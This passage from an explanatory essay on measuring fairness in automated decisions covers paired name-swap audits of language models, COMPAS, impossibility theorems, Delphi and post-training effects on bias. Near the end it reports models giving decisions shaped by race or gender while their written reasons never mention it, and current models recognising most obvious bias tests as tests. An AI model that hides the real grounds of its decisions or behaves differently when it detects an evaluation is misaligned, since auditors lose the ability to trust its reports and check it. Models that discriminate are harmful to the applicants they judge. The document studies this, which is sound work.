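Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer reveal no difference, so the analysis counts the rest. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate gets a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, combines them:

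χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the names made no systematic difference, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a value of about 186. White-named candidates got a "yes" 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, none significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. (Two of those nine results disappear under a stricter threshold that allows for the number of models tested.)

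A model can have a small gap between groups even if changing the name changes many of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3 points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. By subtraction, only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in about 1,460 of these pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in about 2,180. All of these pairs violate the criterion that a name should never change a decision, but McNemar's test measures only the imbalance between the two directions. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also change some answers. An auditor would have to run such pairs to find out how often that happens.

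Results also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The choice between asking the models to rate applicants and asking them to rank applicants had effects about as large as those of the names.

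### Why changing a name is not changing a group

A name signals more than race. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), researchers showed four language models 30 names with no other information, and all four models identified the intended race every time. One model also rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, while another rated none of them that way. No model rated any white-coded name as lower status. If a decision changes with the name, the cause may therefore be race, perceived class or unfamiliarity. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, therefore treats its results as responses to everything a name conveys.

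The same kind of signal can be faint in a longer text. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 identified Black users from their names between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time. A paired test that finds no difference may therefore mean only that the signal was too weak. Even a model that fails to identify a group may respond to it differently. OLMo-2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect changed its responses more than it changed those of any other model in the study.

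A résumé can still suggest the applicant's ethnic group after the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared anonymized résumés that differed only in the languages listed. On all four models tested, success rates differed depending on which ethnic group the languages suggested, even though the researchers had excluded jobs with explicit language requirements.

A larger problem is that a person's group may have affected more than a paired test changes. Swapping the name on a loan application leaves the income, address and credit history unchanged. If the invented lender never uses names, it will pass every paired test that swaps them and still approve 38% of one group and 50% of the other. In effect, the test checks what Corbett-Davies and Goel call anti-classification, which requires the same decision for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic. A system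 can fail it for a defensible reason. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate risk tools for women and men to avoid overstating women's risk, and a paired test on sex would flag those tools.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to treating race as something that could be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. Race, in this view, consists of social meanings and practices. Calling a decision discriminatory is partly a moral judgment about how those practices ought to affect people, and measuring a difference cannot supply that judgment. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise concludes that counterfactual criteria may require an incoherent theory of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the usual way around the problem, which is to define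 the effect of race as the effect of perceiving someone's race.

The objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness than for the paired test, because Kusner's method has to specify what a particular person's life would have been like in another group and a paired test does not. Whatever race is, GPT-3.5-turbo favored the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and the Black-named one in 443, and an employer would want to know that. The result doesn't show whether the preference was for race, class or something else the names conveyed, or how wrong it was.

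### Passing for race and for sex, failing for Black women

Suppose now that Group A is white, Group B is Black, and half of the good borrowers in each group are women. The lender's approvals among people who would repay might look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 85 of 125 (68%) | 115 of 125 (92%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| **Black** | 75 of 75 (100%) | 45 of 75 (60%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
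| **Both** | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity by race and by sex, approving 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group, and still turn away 40% of the Black women who would repay and none of the Black men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result, though it can arise without any intent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that in later experiments, common methods for making systems fair often equalized rates for single characteristics but left large gaps for combinations of them.

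Checking four combinations is easy, but the number grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no characteristics there are at least 2¹⁸ possible subgroups, or about 262,000. An auditor can't insist on equal rates for every conceivable subgroup either, because any imperfect system is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a large collection of subgroups in advance, using only protected characteristics, and weight each gap by the subgroup's size:

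(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

For equal opportunity, a subgroup's share counts only members who would repay. Black women who would repay are 75 of the 1,000 applicants, and their approval rate is 20 points below the overall 80%, which gives 0.075 × 0.20 = 0.015. The lender fails if the tolerance γ is 0.01 and passes if it is 0.02. The gap is weighted by the subgroup's share because rates for small subgroups are unreliable, but this leaves small minorities with little protection. If the lender refused all 10 members of a tiny subgroup who would repay, the result would be 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008, and the lender would pass even with a tolerance of 0.01.

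Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is equivalent to a prediction problem. If a formula using only protected characteristics predicts the lender's decisions better than a constant guess, it picks out a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. Under assumptions that were standard in complexity theory when they wrote, this equivalence means that no fast method always succeeds. Ordinary prediction methods can still do well in practice. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected characteristics, simple regression was enough to find such subgroups and to train a system with roughly equal false positive rates across them. If a search finds a subgroup with a large enough gap, anyone can verify the violation, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

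Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a score multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, such as every subgroup defined by a combination of four recorded facts. The subgroups must be reasonably large, but they need not involve protected characteristics. The lender in the earlier example gave everyone in Group B a score of 0.3. If Group B members with steady incomes repay 70% of the time, their score is far too low, and the lender fails this criterion.

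To correct a score, a developer finds a subgroup and a score value at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than a set tolerance. The developer shifts those scores toward the observed average and repeats the process until no such case remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing score can be corrected this way without becoming less accurate overall. Their method addresses only unfairness that arises in learning a score from data. It treats the recorded outcomes as true, so if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a multicalibrated prediction of arrest will reproduce the difference.

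The table lists what an auditor needs for each criterion besides the system's decisions. Criteria that compare groups also require a record of who belongs to which group.

| Criterion | What has to match | What else an auditor needs | The invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rates | Nothing (decisions only) | Fails: 50% and 38% |
| Conditional demographic parity | Selection rates among people alike on a legitimate factor | The factor, and agreement that it is legitimate | Passes if income counts as legitimate |
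| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | True outcomes | Passes: 80% and 80% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | True outcomes | Passes: 80% and 80%, 20% and 20% |
| Equal precision | Share of selected people with the predicted property | True outcomes of selected people | Fails: 80% and 63% |
| Calibration | Probability of the outcome at each score | Scores and true outcomes | Depends on the scores |
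| Subgroup fairness | Selection or error rates across many subgroups | A collection of subgroups, and true outcomes for error rates | Depends on the tolerance |
| Multicalibration | Scores and actual outcomes within many subgroups | Scores, true outcomes and a collection of subgroups | Depends on the scores |
| Similar treatment of similar people | Chances of approval for similar applicants | A similarity measure | Unknown without one |
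| Counterfactual fairness | Decisions about the same person in different groups | A causal model | Depends on the model |
| Paired test | Decisions on two cases that differ in one signal | A way to submit invented cases | Passes on names if it never uses them |

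## Can one system meet several fairness criteria at once?

The invented lender met equalized odds but failed equal precision. COMPAS, the score courts use to predict reoffending, did roughly the reverse, and its critics and its developer have disagreed since 2016 about whether that makes it unfair. Researchers who studied the dispute proved that when base rates differ between groups, a system that makes mistakes can almost never meet both criteria.

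### The dispute over COMPAS

The dispute began with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see who was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or more as higher-risk. A higher-risk rating was a burden to defendants because the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

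| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share arrested again) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| True positive rate | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating from COMPAS. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with that rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. The scores were also close to calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

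Each side had a practical concern. If the same score meant a higher risk for one race, a judge would have a reason to treat two defendants with that score differently because of their race. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone rated higher-risk. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra sentence is 12 months times the false positive rate. With ProPublica's figures, that is 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants.

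Critics found faults in ProPublica's analysis, but addressing them does not remove the gap in error rates. Some thought that a score of 5 was too low a cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the gap grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake that left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes precision, but hardly affects the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

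### Why the numbers cannot all match

Chouldechova showed that the base rate ties these measures together. The derivation takes three steps, for a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The system correctly selects p × N × (true positive rate) people.
2. For each correct selection, it makes (1 − precision) / precision mistaken ones. At 80% precision, for instance, that is one mistake for every four correct selections.
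3. The group has (1 − p) × N people who lack the predicted property. Dividing the mistaken selections by this number gives the false positive rate.

The N cancels, which leaves:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the last two terms are the same for both groups. If their base rates differ, the first term differs, so the false positive rates must also differ unless the system never selects anyone by mistake.

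In the loan example, Group A has a base rate of 50%, and the lender's precision and true positive rate are both 80%. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. If the lender also reached 80% on both measures in Group B, where the base rate is 30%, its false positive rate there would be 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. It would approve 120 of the 150 good borrowers in Group B and 30 of the 350 who would default.

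The lender could close this gap by changing its decisions for either group. It could lend to 40 more people in Group B who would default, which would raise that group's false positive rate to 20% but cut its precision to 63%. Its results would then match those of the lender in the earlier table. Or it could lower Group A's false positive rate to 8.6% while keeping precision at 80%. By the formula, Group A's true positive rate would then fall to 34%, so the lender would refuse about two thirds of the group's good borrowers.

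For COMPAS, p / (1 − p), the ratio of defendants who reoffended to those who did not, is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. The difference in base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but its size also depended on how COMPAS classified defendants in each group.

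### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's formula covers yes-or-no decisions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance.
- People who have the predicted property get the same average score, y, in both groups.
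- People who lack the property get the same average score, x, in both groups.

Their theorem states that a scoring system can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. That average combines the people who have the property and the people who lack it:

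p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

When two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who has the property then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, the lender can always meet the conditions by giving every applicant the base rate as a score, but that score wouldn't help the lender choose among them.

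The proof applies however the scores are produced, so the conflict would remain if a court replaced COMPAS with judges' own estimates of risk. Adding demographic parity creates a further conflict, because a calibrated score averages 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B, and these averages cannot be equal even if the predictions are perfect.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out exact equality, but an auditor may accept a small gap, and how small depends on the case. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. If Group B's base rate were 48% instead of 30%, a lender with 80% precision and an 80% true positive rate in both groups would have false positive rates of 20% for Group A and 18.5% for Group B, a difference many people would tolerate. Higher accuracy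 also narrows the gap. With the original base rates of 50% and 30%, raising both precision and the true positive rate to 95% would give false positive rates of 5% and 2.1%.

Better information can narrow several gaps at once. Suppose the lender starts with poor information about Group B and approves 90 of its 150 good borrowers and 105 of the 350 who would default. Better records then let the lender approve 120 of the good borrowers and 70 of those who would default. Compared with Group A, the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to zero, the gap in false positive rates from 10 to zero, and the gap in precision from 34 to 17. The lender has to trade one criterion against another only when it has no such improvements left to make.

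### One threshold and different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject the measures that both sides of the COMPAS dispute used. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Error rates and precision can still differ between groups, as they did in the weather and loan examples, because the share of members at each level of risk differs from group to group.

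Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the threshold, and a court's decisions about people close to it show whether the court applies the same standard to everyone. If it does, the least risky Black defendant it detains should be as risky as the least risky white defendant it detains. Error rates, however, average over everyone, including people far from the threshold.

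A system can have a higher false positive rate for one group even when its scores are about equally informative for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel found this in the Broward County data. They measured how often a risk score ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, where guessing would give 50%. Their own model of violent reoffending scored 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less informative by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the 76% for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, so a court using those scores would meet the criterion of equal false positive rates but would detain Black defendants almost at random.

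A harmful policy can also make the false positive rate look better. Suppose police start arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offenses, and courts release them all. If 1,000 such people joined ProPublica's data and none reoffended, the rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%, although the same 805 people would still be wrongly rated higher risk.

### The cost of equal rates

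Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness constraints would reduce public safety in Broward County. They trained a model on 3,377 defendants to predict arrests for violent crime, without using race, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of defendants. With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black and 18% of white defendants. Among people who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. The researchers then found the group-specific thresholds that met each fairness criterion with the smallest loss of public safety.

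| What the court equalizes | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a related calculation, Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants whose risk is above 25%. To equalize false positive rates with as little overall harm as possible, a court would have to detain white defendants above a 17% risk and Black defendants only above 31%. (One sentence in the paper reverses these thresholds, but the rest of the argument requires this order.) The court would then jail some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it. Since most victims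 of violent crime know the offender, the harm from those releases would fall largely on Black communities.

These results are a serious objection to adjusting thresholds to equalize error rates, but they are less decisive about whether a single threshold is fair. The model predicts arrests, so any racial bias in whom the police arrest distorts its risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this problem has no easy solution. They favor predicting violent crime because earlier research suggests that arrests for it are less biased than arrests for minor offenses.

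The estimates also assume that detention harms everyone equally. If losing a job or a home to pretrial detention hurts one group more, that could justify a higher threshold for that group, even on a strict comparison of harms and benefits. The calculation leaves out long-term effects and alternatives to jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention supervision and social services, which could prevent some crimes without detaining anyone.

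### Hedden's coins

A philosophical version of the objection does without police data altogether. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Chance also sends each person to one of two rooms. A system reads the label, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if the label is above 0.5. It ignores the room. No other method could predict better, and it is hard to see how anyone could call this one unfair to the people in either room. Yet it can produce these results:

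| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Precision | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The system fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal precision, even though the base rates are equal, because the people in Room A had coins that were easier to predict. It meets only calibration, because each label is the coin's true chance. Hedden concludes that none of the other statistical criteria is necessary for fairness, and that calibration may be. If so, the impossibility theorems do not show that unfairness is inevitable, because a system can fail the other criteria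 without being unfair.

Several philosophers reply that real groups are unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, where nothing about a room caused its members' coins to be hard to call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarizes two versions. Grant points out that people from disadvantaged groups often lack the recorded features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower in a poor neighborhood has trouble proving their reliability. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without making predictions for others unreasonably worse. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a direct reply to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

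Anyone who treats calibration as necessary for fairness has to say which groups it must hold for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that an imperfect score can be calibrated for one pair of groups but never for every group a person belongs to. COMPAS, for example, was close to calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel show that women who scored 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time.

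Another response, proposed by Beigang, is to match people who are alike except for their group and compare error rates and precision on the matched pairs. If the matching equalizes the base rates, the criteria no longer conflict. But matching defendants on prior arrests hides any unfairness in how they came to be arrested.

Hedden's argument is much stronger as an objection to the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves than as a reason for an auditor to ignore them. In the example, everyone can read the true chance off the coin, but an auditor of COMPAS has only an estimate of each defendant's risk, which may be less accurate for one group. Hedden accepts that violating a fairness criterion can be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration alone is probably not enough to establish fairness.

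### Who should choose the criterion

Data can show which criteria a system meets, but choosing among them requires judging which mistakes matter most. The risk threshold for detaining someone also depends on that judgment. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a person who will reoffend is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly rating someone high-risk. Minimizing total harm would mean detaining people above a risk of about 28% at the low estimate and about 6% at the high one. The system's purpose matters too. If a court used COMPAS to offer defendants help with housing or addiction, few people would call a higher false positive rate a burden.

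A developer or vendor knows the system best and can see which criteria are feasible. It also has an incentive to choose a criterion that its product already meets, which is easy to do after seeing the results. Requiring it to name the criterion before testing would make this harder.

The organization using the system knows how its decisions affect people, but its interests may conflict with theirs. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and prefers to measure how decisions affect people's welfare. For example, the lender's threshold leaves out what a good borrower loses when the lender refuses the loan.

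A legislature can weigh interests that a bank has no reason to consider, and voters can remove legislators. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, warn that a legislature would have trouble predicting the results of its rule, because banks would adapt to any rule to serve their own interests while obeying its letter. A single rule for every lender, court and employer would also fit some of them badly. A public agency can instead choose a criterion for one program, as Amsterdam did for a system that flagged welfare applications for investigation.

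The people subject to the decisions know best how the mistakes harm them, but they want different things. A defendant who would not reoffend benefits most from a low false positive rate, while a neighbor who fears a violent defendant may care more about the true positive rate. An agency that consults both would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

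## Can a machine learn what is fair instead of being given a criterion?

To avoid choosing a criterion, an agency could try training a model on people's verdicts about individual cases. Researchers have tried this with everyday morality, and chatbot companies do something similar.

### 1.7 million moral judgments

The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. A user describes a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi gives a short verdict, such as "it's bad". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes how its developers trained a language model to predict 1.7 million crowdworker judgments from existing datasets.

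The later journal paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's judgements matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on examples left out of training. GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, matched them 79.5% of the time without special training. Delphi's judgements also changed sensibly with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong.

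Some of the judgments used to train Delphi came from ETHICS, a dataset that also tests whether a model can apply particular moral theories, such as utilitarianism. After training on 100 examples for each of the five ETHICS tasks, Delphi did better than similar models that lacked its earlier moral training. A model can therefore learn the verdicts of a moral theory in addition to those of a crowd, but someone still has to choose the theory.

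High average agreement can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for this by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those about people identified by wealth or class, mostly the poor and homeless. It rejected none of those about gender or sexual orientation. An agency that handles benefit claims would deal mainly with the people Delphi was wrong about most often.

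Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall figure to 0.2%, so some of the rejections may have described how the world treats poor people. The developers also collected new judgments on questions that the public version had answered badly, which reduced the original 1.3% to 0.7%. In another version, they combined Delphi's predictions with ten written moral principles, such as a rule against killing, and looked for the verdict that best fitted both. They meant this to stop Delphi from approving of genocide if it created jobs.

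Critics objected to the examples themselves. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi's verdicts include medical advice (drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad") and religious rules (a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee). It also asks how anyone could tell whether a sample of situations represents morality. Jiang and colleagues answer that, according to recent work in moral psychology, moral norms can't be coherently separated from social conventions. That defense is reasonable for a model of everyday disapproval, but it is less helpful to a lender, who needs to know whether a refusal is unfair and not just whether people would disapprove of it.

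The public version also gave strange answers. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

### When the crowd breaks the rule

A model that predicted people's judgments perfectly could still conflict with a well-justified rule. MIT's Moral Machine project asked people online whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Polonski (2017), in *Can we teach morality to machines?*, suggests that such answers could help train cars to make moral decisions. He also cites Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which says that a car must not choose between victims by personal features such as age. But the project's results (Awad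 and colleagues, 2018) showed that participants strongly tended to spare the young over the old, so a car that learned this preference accurately would break the German rule.

The same problem could arise in hiring. If most people thought it fair to prefer younger applicants, a model trained on their views would discriminate by age, and measuring its agreement with them would not reveal the discrimination.

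### Moral training in language models

The developer of a chatbot first trains a "base" model to predict text, then teaches it how to respond to users in a second stage called post-training. People write example answers and compare the model's own answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some developers, including Anthropic, also use a model to grade answers against written principles. These principles resemble fairness criteria, but an instruction to avoid discrimination does not specify which rates should match, so data alone cannot show whether the model complies.

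Researchers can still check how this training affects decisions, usually with paired tests. Two early studies, on models since replaced, found gaps in favor of women and racial minorities. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2 for a yes or no on 70 decisions, including loans and parole. For each decision, the prompts varied only the person's age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 prompts in total. Claude 2 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people of color than to white men, and less likely to do so for people over 60.

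Tamkin and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the race and gender gaps. The people who rated answers may have had different preferences from the public, or the model may have overgeneralized from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. They did not test either explanation.

A reminder that discrimination is illegal removed most of the gap. The researchers measured gaps in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". With the best instructions, the average gap was about 0.15, enough to raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 54%.

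*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. The researchers changed names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and asked each model to rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white ones. The pattern remained in one of the models, GPT-3.5, when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

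### Small changes to the task

The early success of anti-discrimination instructions did not carry over to more realistic settings. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed that such instructions nearly eliminated the gaps in simple prompts. They then kept the instructions and added details that an employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or a request to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. For one model, Mistral Small, adding a description of Meta widened the gap between Black and white candidates from 2 to 11 points.

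The gaps were also hard to predict. Three leading models favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. The written reasoning did not help detect these gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and never mentioned either in its reasons.

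Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. At each layer, they found a direction associated with race by comparing the average internal values for texts about Black and white people, and they found one for gender the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its values along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. One model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, but the others lost about 1 point or less.

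Which group is favored can also vary with the model and the decision. In the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results on gender favored women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. On race, OpenAI's models went from favoring white names in 2023 to favoring Black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and a model from 2026 showed no significant gap.

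In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same within each pair. All five models estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. Part of that gap came from wording, such as "technical lead" in the male versions and "people manager" in the female versions. When the researchers held the wording constant, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in four of eight comparisons.

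A much larger gap appeared in mortgage decisions. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations and made a copy of each that kept the applicant's finances but changed the neighborhood to a mostly white one with similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of four small models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of their white-neighborhood copies.

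Llama-3.1-8B was the model that most favored Black names in Gao's hiring test. In the mortgage test, it was harsher on minority neighborhoods in every state and for every group studied, including Black neighborhoods. A hiring audit of this model would have given a lender the wrong idea of which way its bias ran. (The mortgage prompt stated the neighborhood's minority percentage as a number, which a lender could simply leave out. The size of the gap therefore says little about systems that never see that number.)

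The evidence on current models is more reassuring, at least for names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from this year. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models selected Black-named and white-named candidates at rates that differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out a gap much above 0.5 points. In rankings, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any difference in names. But when asked what the request was for, the models described the most obvious tests as checks for bias 89% of the time. The researchers also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, and again found no significant gap.

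Together, these studies suggest that post-training has made newer models treat applicants with different names more equally in simple hiring tests, but has not given them a reliable rule of equal treatment across tasks.

### A bias that post-training seems to add

Most paired tests examine a finished model, so they cannot show which stage of training produced a gap. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose which of two candidates to interview, while the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date. Post-training shifted choices against older candidates by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten models. The average shifts on race and gender slightly favored Black and female candidates, but came largely from a few models.

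In one model family with intermediate versions available, the age bias arose mainly when the model learned from example answers. That stage also brought the biggest improvement in choosing candidates whose skills and experience matched the job, so a developer who undid it to remove the bias would lose much of that improvement.

Post-training also made the models agree with each other more. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones after post-training. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the overall increase to agreement about qualifications, and the difference between groups to bias. If employers used these models, an older applicant rejected by one employer would often have little chance with the next, although each employer's own age gap might look modest.

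### Turning people's judgments into a criterion

Instead of letting a model judge new cases, researchers can use people's answers to write a fairness criterion that an auditor can then check. Some of this work tries to obtain the similarity measure that Dwork and colleagues needed but could not supply. Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies mostly on comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two applicants is more like a third than to give a number. For a loan, a simple version works like this:

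1. Choose a reference applicant, Alice, and ask an expert to order the other applicants by how similar they are to her.
2. Ask for a distance from Alice for a few of them, and use the order to estimate the rest. Suppose Bob is 0.10 away and Carol is 0.35 away.
3. Infer that Bob and Carol are at least 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 apart, because the direct distance from Alice to Carol cannot exceed the distance through Bob.
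4. Require the lender to give Bob and Carol chances of approval that differ by at most 25 percentage points.

If the expert thinks Bob and Carol are really 0.40 apart, the rule would be stricter than necessary, but it would not allow a larger difference in treatment than the expert's measure does.

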